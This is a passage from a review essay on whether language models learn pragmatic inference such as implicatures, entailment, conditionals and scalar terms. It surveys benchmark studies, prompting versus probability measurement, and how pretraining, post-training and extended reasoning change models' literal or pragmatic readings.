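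The result applies to an ideal model that has learned the probabilities of the text perfectly. It also assumes that readers take in everything the first time, so repetition never helps them. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying the test to four-word sentences by counting sentences would require about 10<sup>10</sup> sentences of text, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would require ten million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test also needs the probability of writing the same sentence twice in a row. People rarely do this, so training does little to make the model's estimate accurate.

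Merrill and colleagues got the test to work on a small scale. They invented a language with seven utterances and three possible states of the world, and simulated Gricean speakers who used it. A simple model predicted each utterance from the two before it, and its scores separated entailed pairs from other pairs better than chance. The model also did better than counting whole texts, so the result depended on the model as well as the text.

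### The test on real models and real text

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to real models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The test predicted entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory. Gricean speakers should avoid sentences that the text already entails, but the models tended to give such sentences a higher probability than others. Models that were better at predicting text also did better on this flipped test. In one model followed through pretraining, performance on three of the collections rose sharply at around a billion tokens.

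The direction varied with the type of sentence. Pairs that depended on "all" and "some" showed the flipped pattern, as did passives, while pairs that depended on "and" and "or" fit the original theory.

To find out why, Merrill and colleagues looked for redundant sentences in books, news, Wikipedia and other text. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. Even on a conservative estimate, Gricean speakers would write such a sentence less than once in 20,000 sentences. Of the redundant sentences, 44% repeated something, often for emphasis, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer, after a detailed complaint about watery oysters, ended with "Fairly disappointed in the oysters."

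One possible explanation is that writers repeat themselves in case the reader misses something. The researchers adjusted the test to allow for this, but the results were still flipped. They think a more promising explanation is that writers like to pair a conclusion with reasons that make it easier to take in. This could account for the flip, though not yet for the exceptions. They also acknowledge that the models' probability estimates may be wrong. Merrill and colleagues also issued an erratum for the original proof, because the test can wrongly indicate entailment when two sentences nearly contradict each other.

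So there is good evidence that word prediction makes models sensitive to entailment, but not for the reason the theory gave. This weakens the explanation of "some" less than it might seem to. The entailment test depends on whether people add a sentence that tells the reader nothing new, while the inference from "some" to "not all" depends on whether they write "some" or "all" within a sentence. A reviewer who repeats her points in a closing summary may still write "all" when she means all.

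### Can form alone give meaning?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things people use language to get across. Text contains only the expressions. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the people living there. It can keep up small talk, but it can't help when one of them asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

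Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), summarizing their argument, notes that people don't perceive justice, prime numbers or quarks directly either, and that text is a good source for how such concepts are related. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that uses his name. A model trained on that community's text might refer to him in the same way. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

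The two sides partly mean different things by "meaning". Bender and Koller ask how words connect to the world and to people's intentions, while Piantadosi and Hill ask how concepts connect to each other. Systematicity depends mainly on the connections between concepts. A reader who has never heard of John or Mary can still tell that "John loves Mary" means the same as "Mary is loved by John" and something different from "Mary loves John". Training on word prediction also puts some pressure on a model to learn this difference, because a story in which the lawyer saved the author will usually continue differently from one in which the author saved the lawyer. The pressure is weaker for a sentence about a boy kicking a ball, where a model can get the roles right from the nouns alone.

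The objection applies more strongly to pragmatic inference, because an implicature is by definition something that a speaker means. A model can learn only from intentions that affect the text, but many do. The relation between "some" and "all" is also a relation between words, and a model can learn from text that gloves prevent fingerprints. The objection seems strongest when an implicature depends on something the text leaves out, such as a tone of voice or a glance at the clock. Novelists often describe these, but people chatting online usually don't.

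### The argument in 2026

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that models have learned a good deal of real linguistic structure and that linguists should study how. They don't try to settle whether models understand or refer. Most of their evidence is about grammar, and they grant that a model may handle the form of a sentence without grasping its implications.

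Futrell and Mahowald are bolder about word meaning. A language model represents "fire" slightly differently in every context, with uses about campfires in one cluster and uses about burning buildings in another. They suggest that there may be no need for a strict line between a word's core meaning and its meaning in use, whereas the Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework assumes one from the start. A model without that line would still have to treat "some athletes smoke; indeed, all do" differently from "I have two cats; I don't have a cat", since only the second is a contradiction.

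In a commentary published with the article, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues call language models useless for linguistics. They say the models analyse strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings need not represent only strings, just as children learn language from sound without representing only sounds. This answer defeats the claim that models can't have such structures, but researchers must examine a particular model's internal states to find out whether it has them.

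Goodale and Mascarenhas, who defend Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, raise a different objection. According to Futrell and Mahowald's response, they complain that the article neglects formal semantics, the mathematical study of how word meanings combine. This field deals much less with what "lion" means than with how "every" combines with it. Futrell and Mahowald reply that if rules for combining meanings are central to knowing a language, researchers should be able to find them in any system that knows one. That seems a fair test, provided researchers are also prepared to find something else that does the same job.

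A model won't necessarily learn a pattern just because it appears in text. Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson found no exceptions to an Icelandic gender agreement rule in a corpus of about 2.6 billion words. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones, but the best of the 2024 models tested was right only 57% of the time, and almost all the others scored below chance. Conversational implicatures are much less regular than that rule, so even if writers leave the patterns that RSA predicts, researchers still have to test whether models have learned them.

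## How well do language models work out what speakers imply?

The simplest test is to give models the comprehension questions that psychologists give people. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) did this for seven kinds of inference in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. In one item, a man is leaving home when his wife gestures towards a full garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" The model has to choose what she means. The pragmatic answer is that she wants him to take the garbage out, and the literal answer is that she wants to know his plans. Two other options, such as that she wants him to bring his friends over, are only loosely related to the story.

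The other tests covered white lies, irony, metaphors, jokes missing their punchline, replies that break one of Grice's maxims, and pairs of sentences that may or may not form a coherent story. Each test had 20 to 40 items, and 374 people provided the human baseline. The smallest of the seven models, including GPT-2, did no better than chance. The best, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came close to people on some tests but had the most trouble with jokes, irony and broken maxims. Text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline from five options 55% of the time. On most tests, when it was wrong, it usually chose the literal answer, as people did, so it probably understood the words but not what the speaker implied.

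Hu and colleagues also gave people and models only the remark and the question, without the story. Accuracy fell most on irony for both groups, which makes sense because nobody can tell that "Oh, it is so pleasant here" is ironic without knowing that the speaker's children are fighting in the back of the car. But when they kept the stories and shuffled the words, the models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. The models could apparently answer many questions from the words in a story without following what happened in it.

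### The same questions in 2026

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight newer models 165 English items from the same collection. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97.5%, with 100% on jokes, 97% on irony and 98% on broken maxims. Cao and colleagues switched off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning, so extended reasoning doesn't explain these scores. Small models still struggled. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 chose the right punchline 23% of the time, barely above chance.

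Cao and colleagues also wrote questions about 60 exchanges from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. Gemini scored 78% on jokes, 95% on irony and 87% on broken maxims. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell further, from 93% to 62% on jokes and from 85% to 65% on maxims, although it did slightly better on irony. The models' mistakes were more often literal answers than the mistakes of native speakers who answered the same questions. Gemini also found short exchanges with a yes-or-no meaning, like the one about gloves and fingerprints, harder than the original stories. It scored 86% on 718 of these exchanges, but this is about the same as the human average of 86.2% that *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) cites from Ruis and colleagues.

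The language of the test mattered for some models. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 78% on the written English items to 66% on Chinese versions, which Cao and colleagues had adapted so that idioms and cultural references still worked. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did about equally well in both languages. One would expect this if models learn pragmatics from text, because they would learn it best in the languages most common in their training data, but the models also differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

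### Implicatures in real conversations

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues collected 271 implicatures of four kinds from sentences with "some", newspaper articles, short exchanges written for earlier tests, and recorded telephone conversations. Models read each text with a conclusion, such as "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax", and judged whether it was true. For comparison, 90 people rated how likely the conclusions were. The researchers also gave models the conclusions without the text. The table shows how often people and two of the models accepted the conclusions.

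| Source of the implicature | People | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B without the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "some" | 100% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| Newspaper articles | 90% | 84% | 94% | 71% |
| Short written exchanges | 91% | 81% | 77% | 88% |
| Telephone conversations | 78% | 44% | 60% | 64% |

The last column shows a problem with the test. The right answer is always "true", so a model that tends to answer "true" will score well. Llama accepted every "not all" conclusion without being given the sentence it was supposed to come from, and it did slightly better on telephone conversations without the text than with it. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, beat GPT-5.4 on telephone conversations with 70%, but it accepted 92% of the same conclusions without the conversations. Having the text clearly helped Llama only on the newspaper articles.

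The 44% score may also understate GPT-5.4's ability. In one conversation, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", and the conclusion that they go golfing near their home is likely but not certain. The researchers counted a person as accepting any conclusion that person rated above their own average. Half of the items people rated included a remark that cancelled the implicature, which could lower that average. A person who thought a conclusion was only probable could therefore count as accepting it, while the model had to call it true.

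Cancellation is a better test, because a model can't do well on it by always saying "true". The golfer goes on to say that the house is taking up time, which should make the conclusion less likely. Qwen 3 32B with reasoning lowered the probability it gave the conclusion in 84% of the telephone conversations, compared with 92% for people. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so in 36%, but the researchers had to estimate its probabilities from ten answers per item. If all ten were "false" before the cancellation, the estimate could not go any lower. GPT-5.4's estimate fell in about three quarters of the conversations where it had first accepted the implicature. The equivalent figure for people was 92%, so GPT-5.4 still did worse than people, but by less than it did across all the conversations.

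Some of the remaining errors may have little to do with pragmatics. When the researchers replaced the cancelling remarks with explicit denials, most models still failed to lower their probability for every item, except those with "some". Understanding an explicit denial requires no inference, so these models may have had trouble with negation.

### What "if" suggests

"If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" suggests that if you don't mow it, you won't get the money. Taken literally, though, it allows that you might get $50 for something else, such as cooking dinner. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" has the same form but suggests that there is pizza whether or not you're hungry. Linguists call the second kind of sentence a biscuit conditional. A listener has to use what they know about lawns and pizza to tell the two apart, so one fixed interpretation of "if" isn't enough.

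Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 313 people and 25 models on conditional sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In the critical items, the condition is not met. For example, the lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got his €50, based on what Mary said. People gave the expected answer, "no", to more than 88% of questions like this. For biscuit conditionals, the expected answer was "yes", but people gave it only 57% of the time.

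Eight of the models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4 Fast, almost always treated "if" as "only if". Llama gave the expected answer for 97% of the ordinary conditionals but only 17% of the biscuit conditionals. Twelve others, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rarely gave the expected answer for either kind. Gemini did so for 11% of the ordinary conditionals and 3% of the biscuit ones. Neither the language nor broad features of the models, such as optimization for reasoning, reliably predicted accuracy.

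Morosi and colleagues conclude that the second group follows the logical meaning of "if" and ignores what speakers imply. Gemini did badly on both ordinary and biscuit conditionals. Always answering "no" would have got every ordinary conditional right, and always answering "yes" every biscuit conditional, so Gemini presumably often answered that Mary's statement doesn't settle the matter. That answer is logically correct, and beginning the question with "Based on what Mary says" tends to encourage it. The researchers classified people's answers as true, false or undetermined, but the models' answers only as true or false. So the result is better evidence that these models tend towards a literal reading in this task than that they can't work out the implied meaning. The first group's errors are harder to defend, since those models mostly concluded that if John isn't hungry, there is no pizza.

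### Inferences that listeners can skip

Pan and Kehler (2025), in *Pragmatic Competence in LLMs*, tested whether models make optional inferences that linguists call elicitures. For example, most people who read "Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude" infer that she detests them because they are arrogant and rude. The sentence would make sense without that inference, just as "Melissa detests the children who live in La Jolla" makes sense without a reason. Other inferences are necessary, and a listener who misses the point of "Are you going out?" has misunderstood the speaker.

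They wrote 60 sets of four sentences, combining "detests" or "babysits" with each of the two descriptions of the children, and varied the words from set to set. For five models whose probabilities they could read, they added ", and I don't know why" to each sentence. This ending is odd if the sentence has just supplied a reason. All four versions of Llama 3.2 gave the ending a lower probability when the children Melissa detested were rude than when they lived in La Jolla. The description made less difference with "babysits", so neither "rude" nor "detests" alone explains the result. GPT-2 showed none of these effects. Two of the Llama models were base models, which suggests that word prediction alone can produce this inference.

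A second experiment tested whether models also expect such reasons before they appear. After "Melissa babysits the children of the musician who", English readers tend to expect "is", because they take "who" to refer to the nearer noun. When "detests" replaces "babysits", they are more open to "are", because they expect to hear what is wrong with the children. All the Llama models shifted in the same direction, but GPT-2 did not. Pan and Kehler also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to choose between the two words. Only GPT-4 showed the shift, although all three had found the reasons in the first experiment. Pan and Kehler suggest that the question format may have hidden what the other two could do.

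Who a pronoun refers to can also depend on what the people in the sentence know. In "Mary asked her daughter Sally if she understood the assignment", readers take "she" to be Sally, because Sally would know the answer. If Mary asks her tutor instead, readers tend to take "she" to be Mary. A model that had only learned that pronouns usually refer to the subject would interpret the tutor sentence correctly but not the daughter sentence. According to *The emergence of flexible perspective reasoning in large language models* (2025), models had until recently largely failed to reproduce this pattern. The study compares newer models with people and tracks models through training to find when the preference for subjects and the more flexible interpretation each appear.

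Apparent pragmatic inference sometimes has a simpler partial explanation. McGee, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Inference in Vision-Language Transformers*, showed two models a picture of a big hammer, a small hammer, a big cork and a small lobster. Someone who says "point to the big" is probably about to say "hammer", because "the cork" would have been clear without "big". Both models found "hammer" more likely than "cork", but they also favored "hammer" after "point to the", where it would be unclear which hammer the speaker meant. This preference may simply have come from the picture containing more hammers than corks. McGee and colleagues then used a picture with equal numbers of each: two hammers of different sizes and two identical big corks. The models still found "the big hammer" more likely than "the big cork", so they had some sensitivity to what a listener needs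 to know.

### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

Pan and Kehler measured probabilities where they could because of an argument in Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). To test whether a model has learned that "The keys to the cabinet" needs a plural verb, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Asking makes the task harder because the model must also understand the question and report on its own predictions. In tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar with six models, reading the probabilities usually worked at least as well as asking, and the two methods agreed less as the questions became less like ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't prove that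 a model lacks the knowledge.

None of their tests involved pragmatics. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to scalar implicatures, which vary in strength. "Some" strongly suggests "not all", but "warm" only weakly suggests "not hot". A model that interprets these words as people do should show the same variation. Cho took 60 pairs of words from an earlier study of people and used GPT-4o to help produce 100 sentences for each pair, or 6,000 items. Cho tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Qwen2, the largest with 7 billion weights.

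For the direct measure, Cho compared the probabilities the models gave to "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". Cho also asked the models, in three wordings, what they could conclude from "The movie is good". The models judged each conclusion separately in one experiment and chose between the two in the other.

The direct measure gave fewer pragmatic answers than the questions in almost every condition, contrary to what Hu and Levy had found. The difference was largest for Qwen2, which scored very low on the direct measure but close to 100% on several of the questions that offered a choice. The two methods also hardly agreed on individual items. Correlations were typically between 0.10 and 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement, and some were negative.

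Human-like variation between word pairs appeared only in some conditions. Flan-T5 showed it clearly in its direct probabilities and in its answers to most of the questions, except when the smallest model judged conclusions separately. Qwen2's direct probabilities varied little. Its answers varied much more when it judged conclusions separately, but showed practically no variation in eight of nine conditions when it chose between two conclusions. A model that infers "not hot" from "warm" as readily as "not all" from "some" can get a perfect score without interpreting the words as people do.

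Qwen2's answers may be uniform simply because it always chose the first option. In the format Cho describes, that option is always the pragmatic conclusion, so a model that did this would get every answer right. Hu and Levy swapped the order of the options to guard against this, but Cho doesn't mention doing so.

The direct measure has two problems here. "The movie is not excellent" is one word longer than the alternative, which tends to lower its probability. More importantly, people usually don't state what they have just implied. Someone who calls a movie good to suggest that it isn't excellent has little reason to add "The movie is not excellent". A low probability for that sentence may therefore accurately predict what people write, even if the model has drawn the inference. This makes Hu and Levy's argument less convincing for pragmatics than for grammar, where writers normally produce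 the correct verb. Pan and Kehler's measure largely avoids these problems because the words they added conflict with the inference, and they compared the same words after different sentences.

The wording of the question can decide the result, even with the same model and the same items. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tests sentences that express an ordinary event in an unusual way. Saying that Larry "caused the car to stop" suggests that he didn't just press the brake, much as Grice's reviewer suggested that a performance was poor by avoiding the word "sang". When the prompt asked directly whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, Gemini Flash-Lite called all 188 items neutral. That is a reasonable answer to a question about logic, but it was not the pragmatic answer to any of the items. Asking the model to reason step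 by step raised the share of pragmatic answers from zero to 22%, and a prompt based on the pragmatic principle raised it to 100%. The model could apply the principle when the prompt called for it, but that doesn't show that it would do so in conversation.

The format also matters for larger models. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, extended reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more pragmatic when the possible answers were "yes" and "no", but less so when it had three options. Much of the increase came from a greater tendency to say "yes".

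### Could the models have memorized the answers?

Hu and colleagues' questions have been online since 2022, so Gemini 3.5 Flash may have seen them in training. Its 94.7% on the Chinese versions is slightly better evidence because Cao and colleagues created those, but a model that knew the English answers might still recognize the stories. The sitcom questions are more informative because Gemini did worst on the jokes, where the correct answer is the original punchline. Transcripts of the show are online, so the jokes should have been the easiest part if Gemini had relied mainly on memory. Cao and colleagues had also shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names to make them harder to recognize. The lower scores on the sitcom questions could mean that memory had helped with the older ones, or that real dialogue is harder.

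Newly collected material gives a clearer answer because models cannot do well on it by remembering published answers. For the number-guessing game in *On the Same Wavelength?*, the researchers recruited 708 people to write new clues and guess the numbers from them. In most model families, the best model's average guesses correlated above 0.9 with people's. But people's guesses were more spread out than the models', so a model can be right about as often as people without reproducing how much people differ from one another. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026) also used newly written stories, alongside published ones. It reports that a system that explained remarks by looking for broken conversational maxims matched people's answers better than a language model that answered in one step.

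A model that has not memorized a test might still guess the answers without reading all of it. Ruis and colleagues checked for this by showing models only the first half of each exchange, and most models' accuracy fell to about chance. On Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' test, by contrast, some models did well without seeing any of the conversation. New test items would not prevent this, because a model can guess that "not all" is true without having seen the particular sentence before.

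Several of these results may no longer hold. Text-davinci-002 struggled with jokes, but Gemini 3.5 Flash got all the jokes in the same collection right. Hu and Levy used models from 2022 or earlier, and Cho's were small and already two years old, so neither study shows how far answers and probabilities diverge in today's largest models. Outside researchers often can't check because companies don't give them access to the full probabilities. Morosi and colleagues ran their tests in October and November 2025, so newer models might handle the lawn and pizza examples differently. Anyone who repeats the experiment should also count "it doesn't say" as a separate answer for models, as the researchers did for people.

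## Which stage of training produces pragmatic inference?

The first large comparison suggested that pragmatic inference comes from post-training. Ruis and colleagues tested models on 600 exchanges in which a reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan answers "I have to work". The base models gave the right meaning the higher probability in 51% to 61% of the exchanges, compared with 50% for guessing and an average of 86.2% for people. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored 57.7%.

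Not all post-training helped. A model fine-tuned on conversations scored 53%. Two models fine-tuned on many standard language tasks, with one instruction for each task, scored 56% and 61%. OpenAI's models scored between 71% and 82%, with GPT-4 scoring highest. Ruis and colleagues attribute these higher scores to training in which every example has its own instruction, much like a user's request, but OpenAI had not published how it trained these models.

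Cohere's models allow a cleaner comparison, because Command is one of the company's base models with instruction training added. With no solved examples in the prompt, both did poorly, with the base model scoring 58.5% and Command 60.2%. One solved example raised the base model to 63.0% and Command to 72.8%. A single example is unlikely to teach a model what implicatures are, so the researchers suspected that it only showed what kind of answer they wanted. They repeated the test with random answers in the examples, and Command did just as well. Command could evidently work out many of the replies already, but this didn't show in its scores until the format was clear. The base model may have had a similar problem, although examples helped it less.

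### Newer base models

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in 22 models. Eighteen are versions of six models whose developers released one from each stage of training: the base model, the version trained on example answers, and the version after preference tuning (training on rankings of answers). The other four are base models from the Qwen3 family.

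The models had to explain why someone would choose one reply over another, rather than choose between yes and no. For example, if a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?", "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" is candid, while "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" is a joke that also means yes. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of replies and a reference explanation for each reply. Three of the researchers checked all 1,298 pairs and kept the 650 that all three approved. Each reply was a separate test item, making 1,300 in total.

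GPT-4.1 then compared the models' explanations with the references and scored them out of 10. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, while preference-tuned models generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also chose between explanations from different stages of the same model. For OLMo-2-7B, it chose the preference-tuned version over the base version 89% of the time. The exception was OLMo-2-32B, whose base version beat the version trained on example answers by 56.7% to 43.2% but lost to the preference-tuned version by 85.8% to 14.2%.

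The main weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the reference answers and GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded against them. Preference tuning may have taught models to write explanations like GPT-4o's. Two trained annotators also rated a sample, and their scores agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's (correlations between 0.65 and 0.85). This agreement is a good reason to trust the grader, but it doesn't show whether a model scored well because it understood a reply or because it wrote well about it.

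One published example shows how the two can mix. A painter asks his brother to move a ladder, and the possible replies are "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now" and "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The base version of OLMo-2-7B explained the first reply correctly but wrongly claimed that the second might not be an offer to move the ladder. The version trained on example answers avoided this mistake by not discussing the second reply. The preference-tuned version compared both replies and added that the first makes the speaker seem considerate. Its explanation is clearly the best of the three, but partly because it is more thorough.

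Yu and colleagues also repeated the older yes-or-no test, which does not depend on a grader. Without any solved examples, the three OLMo-2 base models scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, about as well as most of the OpenAI models in the original study. Qwen3-0.6B, with fewer than a billion weights, scored 63.8%, ahead of GPT-3. Ruis and colleagues had extended the trend from smaller to larger versions of GPT-3 and estimated that a base model of that kind would need 642 billion weights to match people. None of the newer base models matched people, but they got much closer than GPT-3 with far fewer weights.

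More pretraining text probably explains part of this. Qwen3's developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo-2-7B, and the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model scored slightly higher than OLMo-2-7B on the explanation task (6.48 against 6.13). Model size matters too. GPT-4.1 chose the explanations of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 base model over those of the 8-billion-weight one about two thirds of the time, although both were trained on the same text. But the newer models' training text may also include the test, which was already online, and chatbot conversations, which would make the effects of pretraining harder to separate from those of post-training. Even so, the old result no longer supports the claim that models score close to chance after pretraining alone.

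### What extra thinking does

Developers now often use post-training to teach models to write out their reasoning before they answer. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, prompting GPT-4 to reason had already raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 86.5%. Models kept misinterpreting the reply "You can't rely on it" to the question "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" When GPT-4 reasoned first, it usually worked out that there is a bus, but an unreliable one. Reasoning lowered an older OpenAI model's accuracy from 74.5% to 67.3%.

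In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou and colleagues asked how thinking changes the way a language model interprets "some" and "or". Theories of how people understand these words lead to opposite predictions. On one theory, it takes effort to infer "not all" from "some". This would explain why adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals" take longer to answer than adults who accept it, and why adults reject it less often under time pressure. If this theory also applies to models, a model that thinks more should infer "not all" more often. On another theory, "not all" comes to mind automatically, and listeners drop it when they check what the sentence strictly says, so more thinking could lead a model to infer it less often.

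The researchers kept each model's weights fixed and varied only how much it thought before answering. In a typical item, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model has to decide whether the speaker believes that not all teenagers criticize him. Of 40 models with openly available weights, 30 chose at least one of two readings, "not all" and "not both", significantly less often when they thought. For Qwen3-32B, "not all" fell by 51 percentage points and "not both" by 47. For GPT-5, whose weights are not public, they fell by 21 and 19 points between the lowest and highest effort settings. Of the other ten open models, five showed no clear change, four changed in the opposite direction, and one changed only in one answer format.

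Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues had found signs of the same effect. On their sentences with "some", reasoning lowered acceptance of the implicature from 89% to 59% in Qwen3-14B and from 80% to 67% in GPT-5.2. But it made no difference to Qwen3-4B, and it raised acceptance from 0% to 98% in the smallest Qwen3 model. When Kou and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-8B with a much higher limit on thinking, acceptance fell from 100% to 65%. But thinking also helped the model notice when a speaker cancelled the implicature, raising the share of cancellations it recognized from 46% to 94%.

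With thinking, accuracy on inferences that depend on context mostly held steady or improved. Qwen3-8B gained 10.7 points on metaphors and 17.5 points on a set of indirect answers. In one of these, someone considering a new job is asked "Do you want a new challenge?" and replies that work has been boring. None of the 14 models tested on the indirect answers became significantly worse at them. Qwen3-8B also gained 6.5 points on the exchanges from Ruis and colleagues, but with only 95 items this could be chance.

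The results for pairs of adjectives such as "good" and "excellent" were mixed. Thinking made Qwen3-8B slightly more likely to infer "not excellent" from "good", and Qwen3-4B less likely. So the shift towards literal readings doesn't occur for every scalar implicature. It is most consistent for "some" and "or", which logic textbooks define. A model trained to solve many mathematics problems might easily treat a question about these words as a logic exercise.

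### Answer formats that reverse the result

In the main format, "yes" is always the pragmatic answer, so a model that becomes more inclined to say "no" after thinking will look more literal even if its understanding of "some" hasn't changed. To check for this, Kou and colleagues reworded the question for some models so that "no" was the pragmatic answer. Thinking made Qwen3-8B 28.2 points less pragmatic with the original wording but 22.7 points more pragmatic with the new one. It made Qwen3.5-9B more literal with both wordings.

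The researchers also tried a format with three options: the second sentence must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. Of 24 models, 21 became more literal on at least one of the two words. These included Qwen3-8B, by 34 points on "some", and two of the four models that had become less literal in the earlier format, Granite-3.3 and a small Nemotron model. The other two of those four, Magistral-Small and an early version of openPangu, had mainly become more likely to answer "yes".

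Some of the disagreement remains. Thinking made both versions of DeepSeek-V4 more likely to infer "not all", by 9 and 17 points, but the researchers tested them only with "yes" and "no". It made Claude Opus 4.8 slightly more pragmatic with both wordings of the question but hardly changed its answers when given three options. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the effect of thinking reversed direction between formats.

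The three-option format avoids the problem with "yes" and "no", but it also changes the question. The model has to assume that the first sentence is true and decide whether the second "must be true". "Some" does not entail "not all", so a model that becomes more literal in this format is becoming more accurate. The format does show that a preference for "no" can't explain the whole effect, but it is much weaker evidence that thinking makes models misunderstand speakers.

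### Cutting the reasoning short

To find out when the answers change, Kou and colleagues let models write their full reasoning, then cut it off at various points and made them answer from the part that remained. On 300 items with "some", Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens, and 1.1% after the full reasoning. The pattern for "or" was similar. The study's title describes models as first entertaining the pragmatic reading and then cancelling it.

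Not every model showed the early rise. Qwen3-32B showed only a fall, mostly after the first 128 tokens. Skywork-OR1 dropped within the first 32 tokens and then stayed level. Even in Qwen3-8B, the average combines two patterns of reasoning. In 67% of cases, the model gave the pragmatic answer at one or more of the early cuts but the literal answer at the end. In 31%, it gave the literal answer every time. The 67% may slightly overstate the first pattern, because a model that was wavering between answers could give the pragmatic one at one of up to eight cuts.

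The researchers published a sample of reasoning that suggests how this can happen. The question was whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. The model's reasoning included the points that all elephants are mammals, that "some" is still true because it means at least one, and that the sentence was perhaps not the most precise. The reasoning alternated between these points, and the researchers cut it off where it began to reconsider the answer. By then it contained both relevant considerations but had not yet settled which one the question was about.

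The experiment shows that the model gives a different answer when forced to answer early in its reasoning than when it finishes. It doesn't show what the model would have concluded at that early point on its own, since it doesn't normally stop there. The words in the reasoning also don't reliably indicate when the answer changes. The researchers had predicted that words such as "technically" would come just before the switch to a literal answer, but this happened in only 21% of the cases where Qwen3-8B switched, and such words were just as common when it didn't switch.

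### Comparing versions from different stages

Kou and colleagues also looked for the training stage at which models start to prefer the literal reading. They compared released versions of several models without letting them reason before answering. They gave each model four solved examples and recorded which answer it assigned the higher probability. The table shows the percentage of pragmatic answers for "some" and "or", and accuracy on indirect replies from the older yes-or-no test.

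| Model and stage | "Some": not all | "Or": not both | Indirect replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, base | 75.6 | 74.7 | 67.0 |
| then trained on reasoning traces | 39.7 | 50.5 | 76.8 |
| then preference-tuned | 53.8 | 48.5 | 75.1 |
| then reinforcement learning | 32.1 | 42.4 | 74.7 |
| OLMo-3, reinforcement learning on maths straight from base | 78.2 | 77.8 | 67.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 43.6 | 31.3 | 69.8 |
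| then trained on example answers | 42.3 | 31.3 | 73.3 |
| then preference-tuned | 37.2 | 19.2 | 70.5 |
| then reinforcement learning | 24.4 | 16.2 | 70.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B, trained on example answers | 46.2 | 5.1 | 76.5 |
| then preference-tuned | 14.1 | 2.0 | 73.7 |
| then reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 2.0 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 41.0 | 7.1 | 66.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.9 | 65.7 | 73.7 |

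In OLMo-3, the "not all" reading fell by almost half when the developers trained the model on reasoning traces, which are written-out solutions to problems. Preference tuning partly reversed the fall, and reinforcement learning then took the reading lower still. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards the model when a checker finds its answer to a problem correct. In Tülu-3, the reading fell sharply with preference tuning and did not change with reinforcement learning. The table has no figures for Tülu-3's base model, so it can't show whether training on example answers had already lowered the reading.

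The researchers had predicted that reinforcement learning would reduce the pragmatic reading, since it rewards strict correctness. The reading did become less common during that stage in OLMo-3 and OLMo-2, which partly fits the prediction. But when the developers of OLMo-3 applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the rate of the "not all" reading stayed at 78.2% after training on maths and rose to 94.9% after training on a mixture of tasks. So rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself remove the pragmatic reading, and its effect seems to depend on the model's earlier training.

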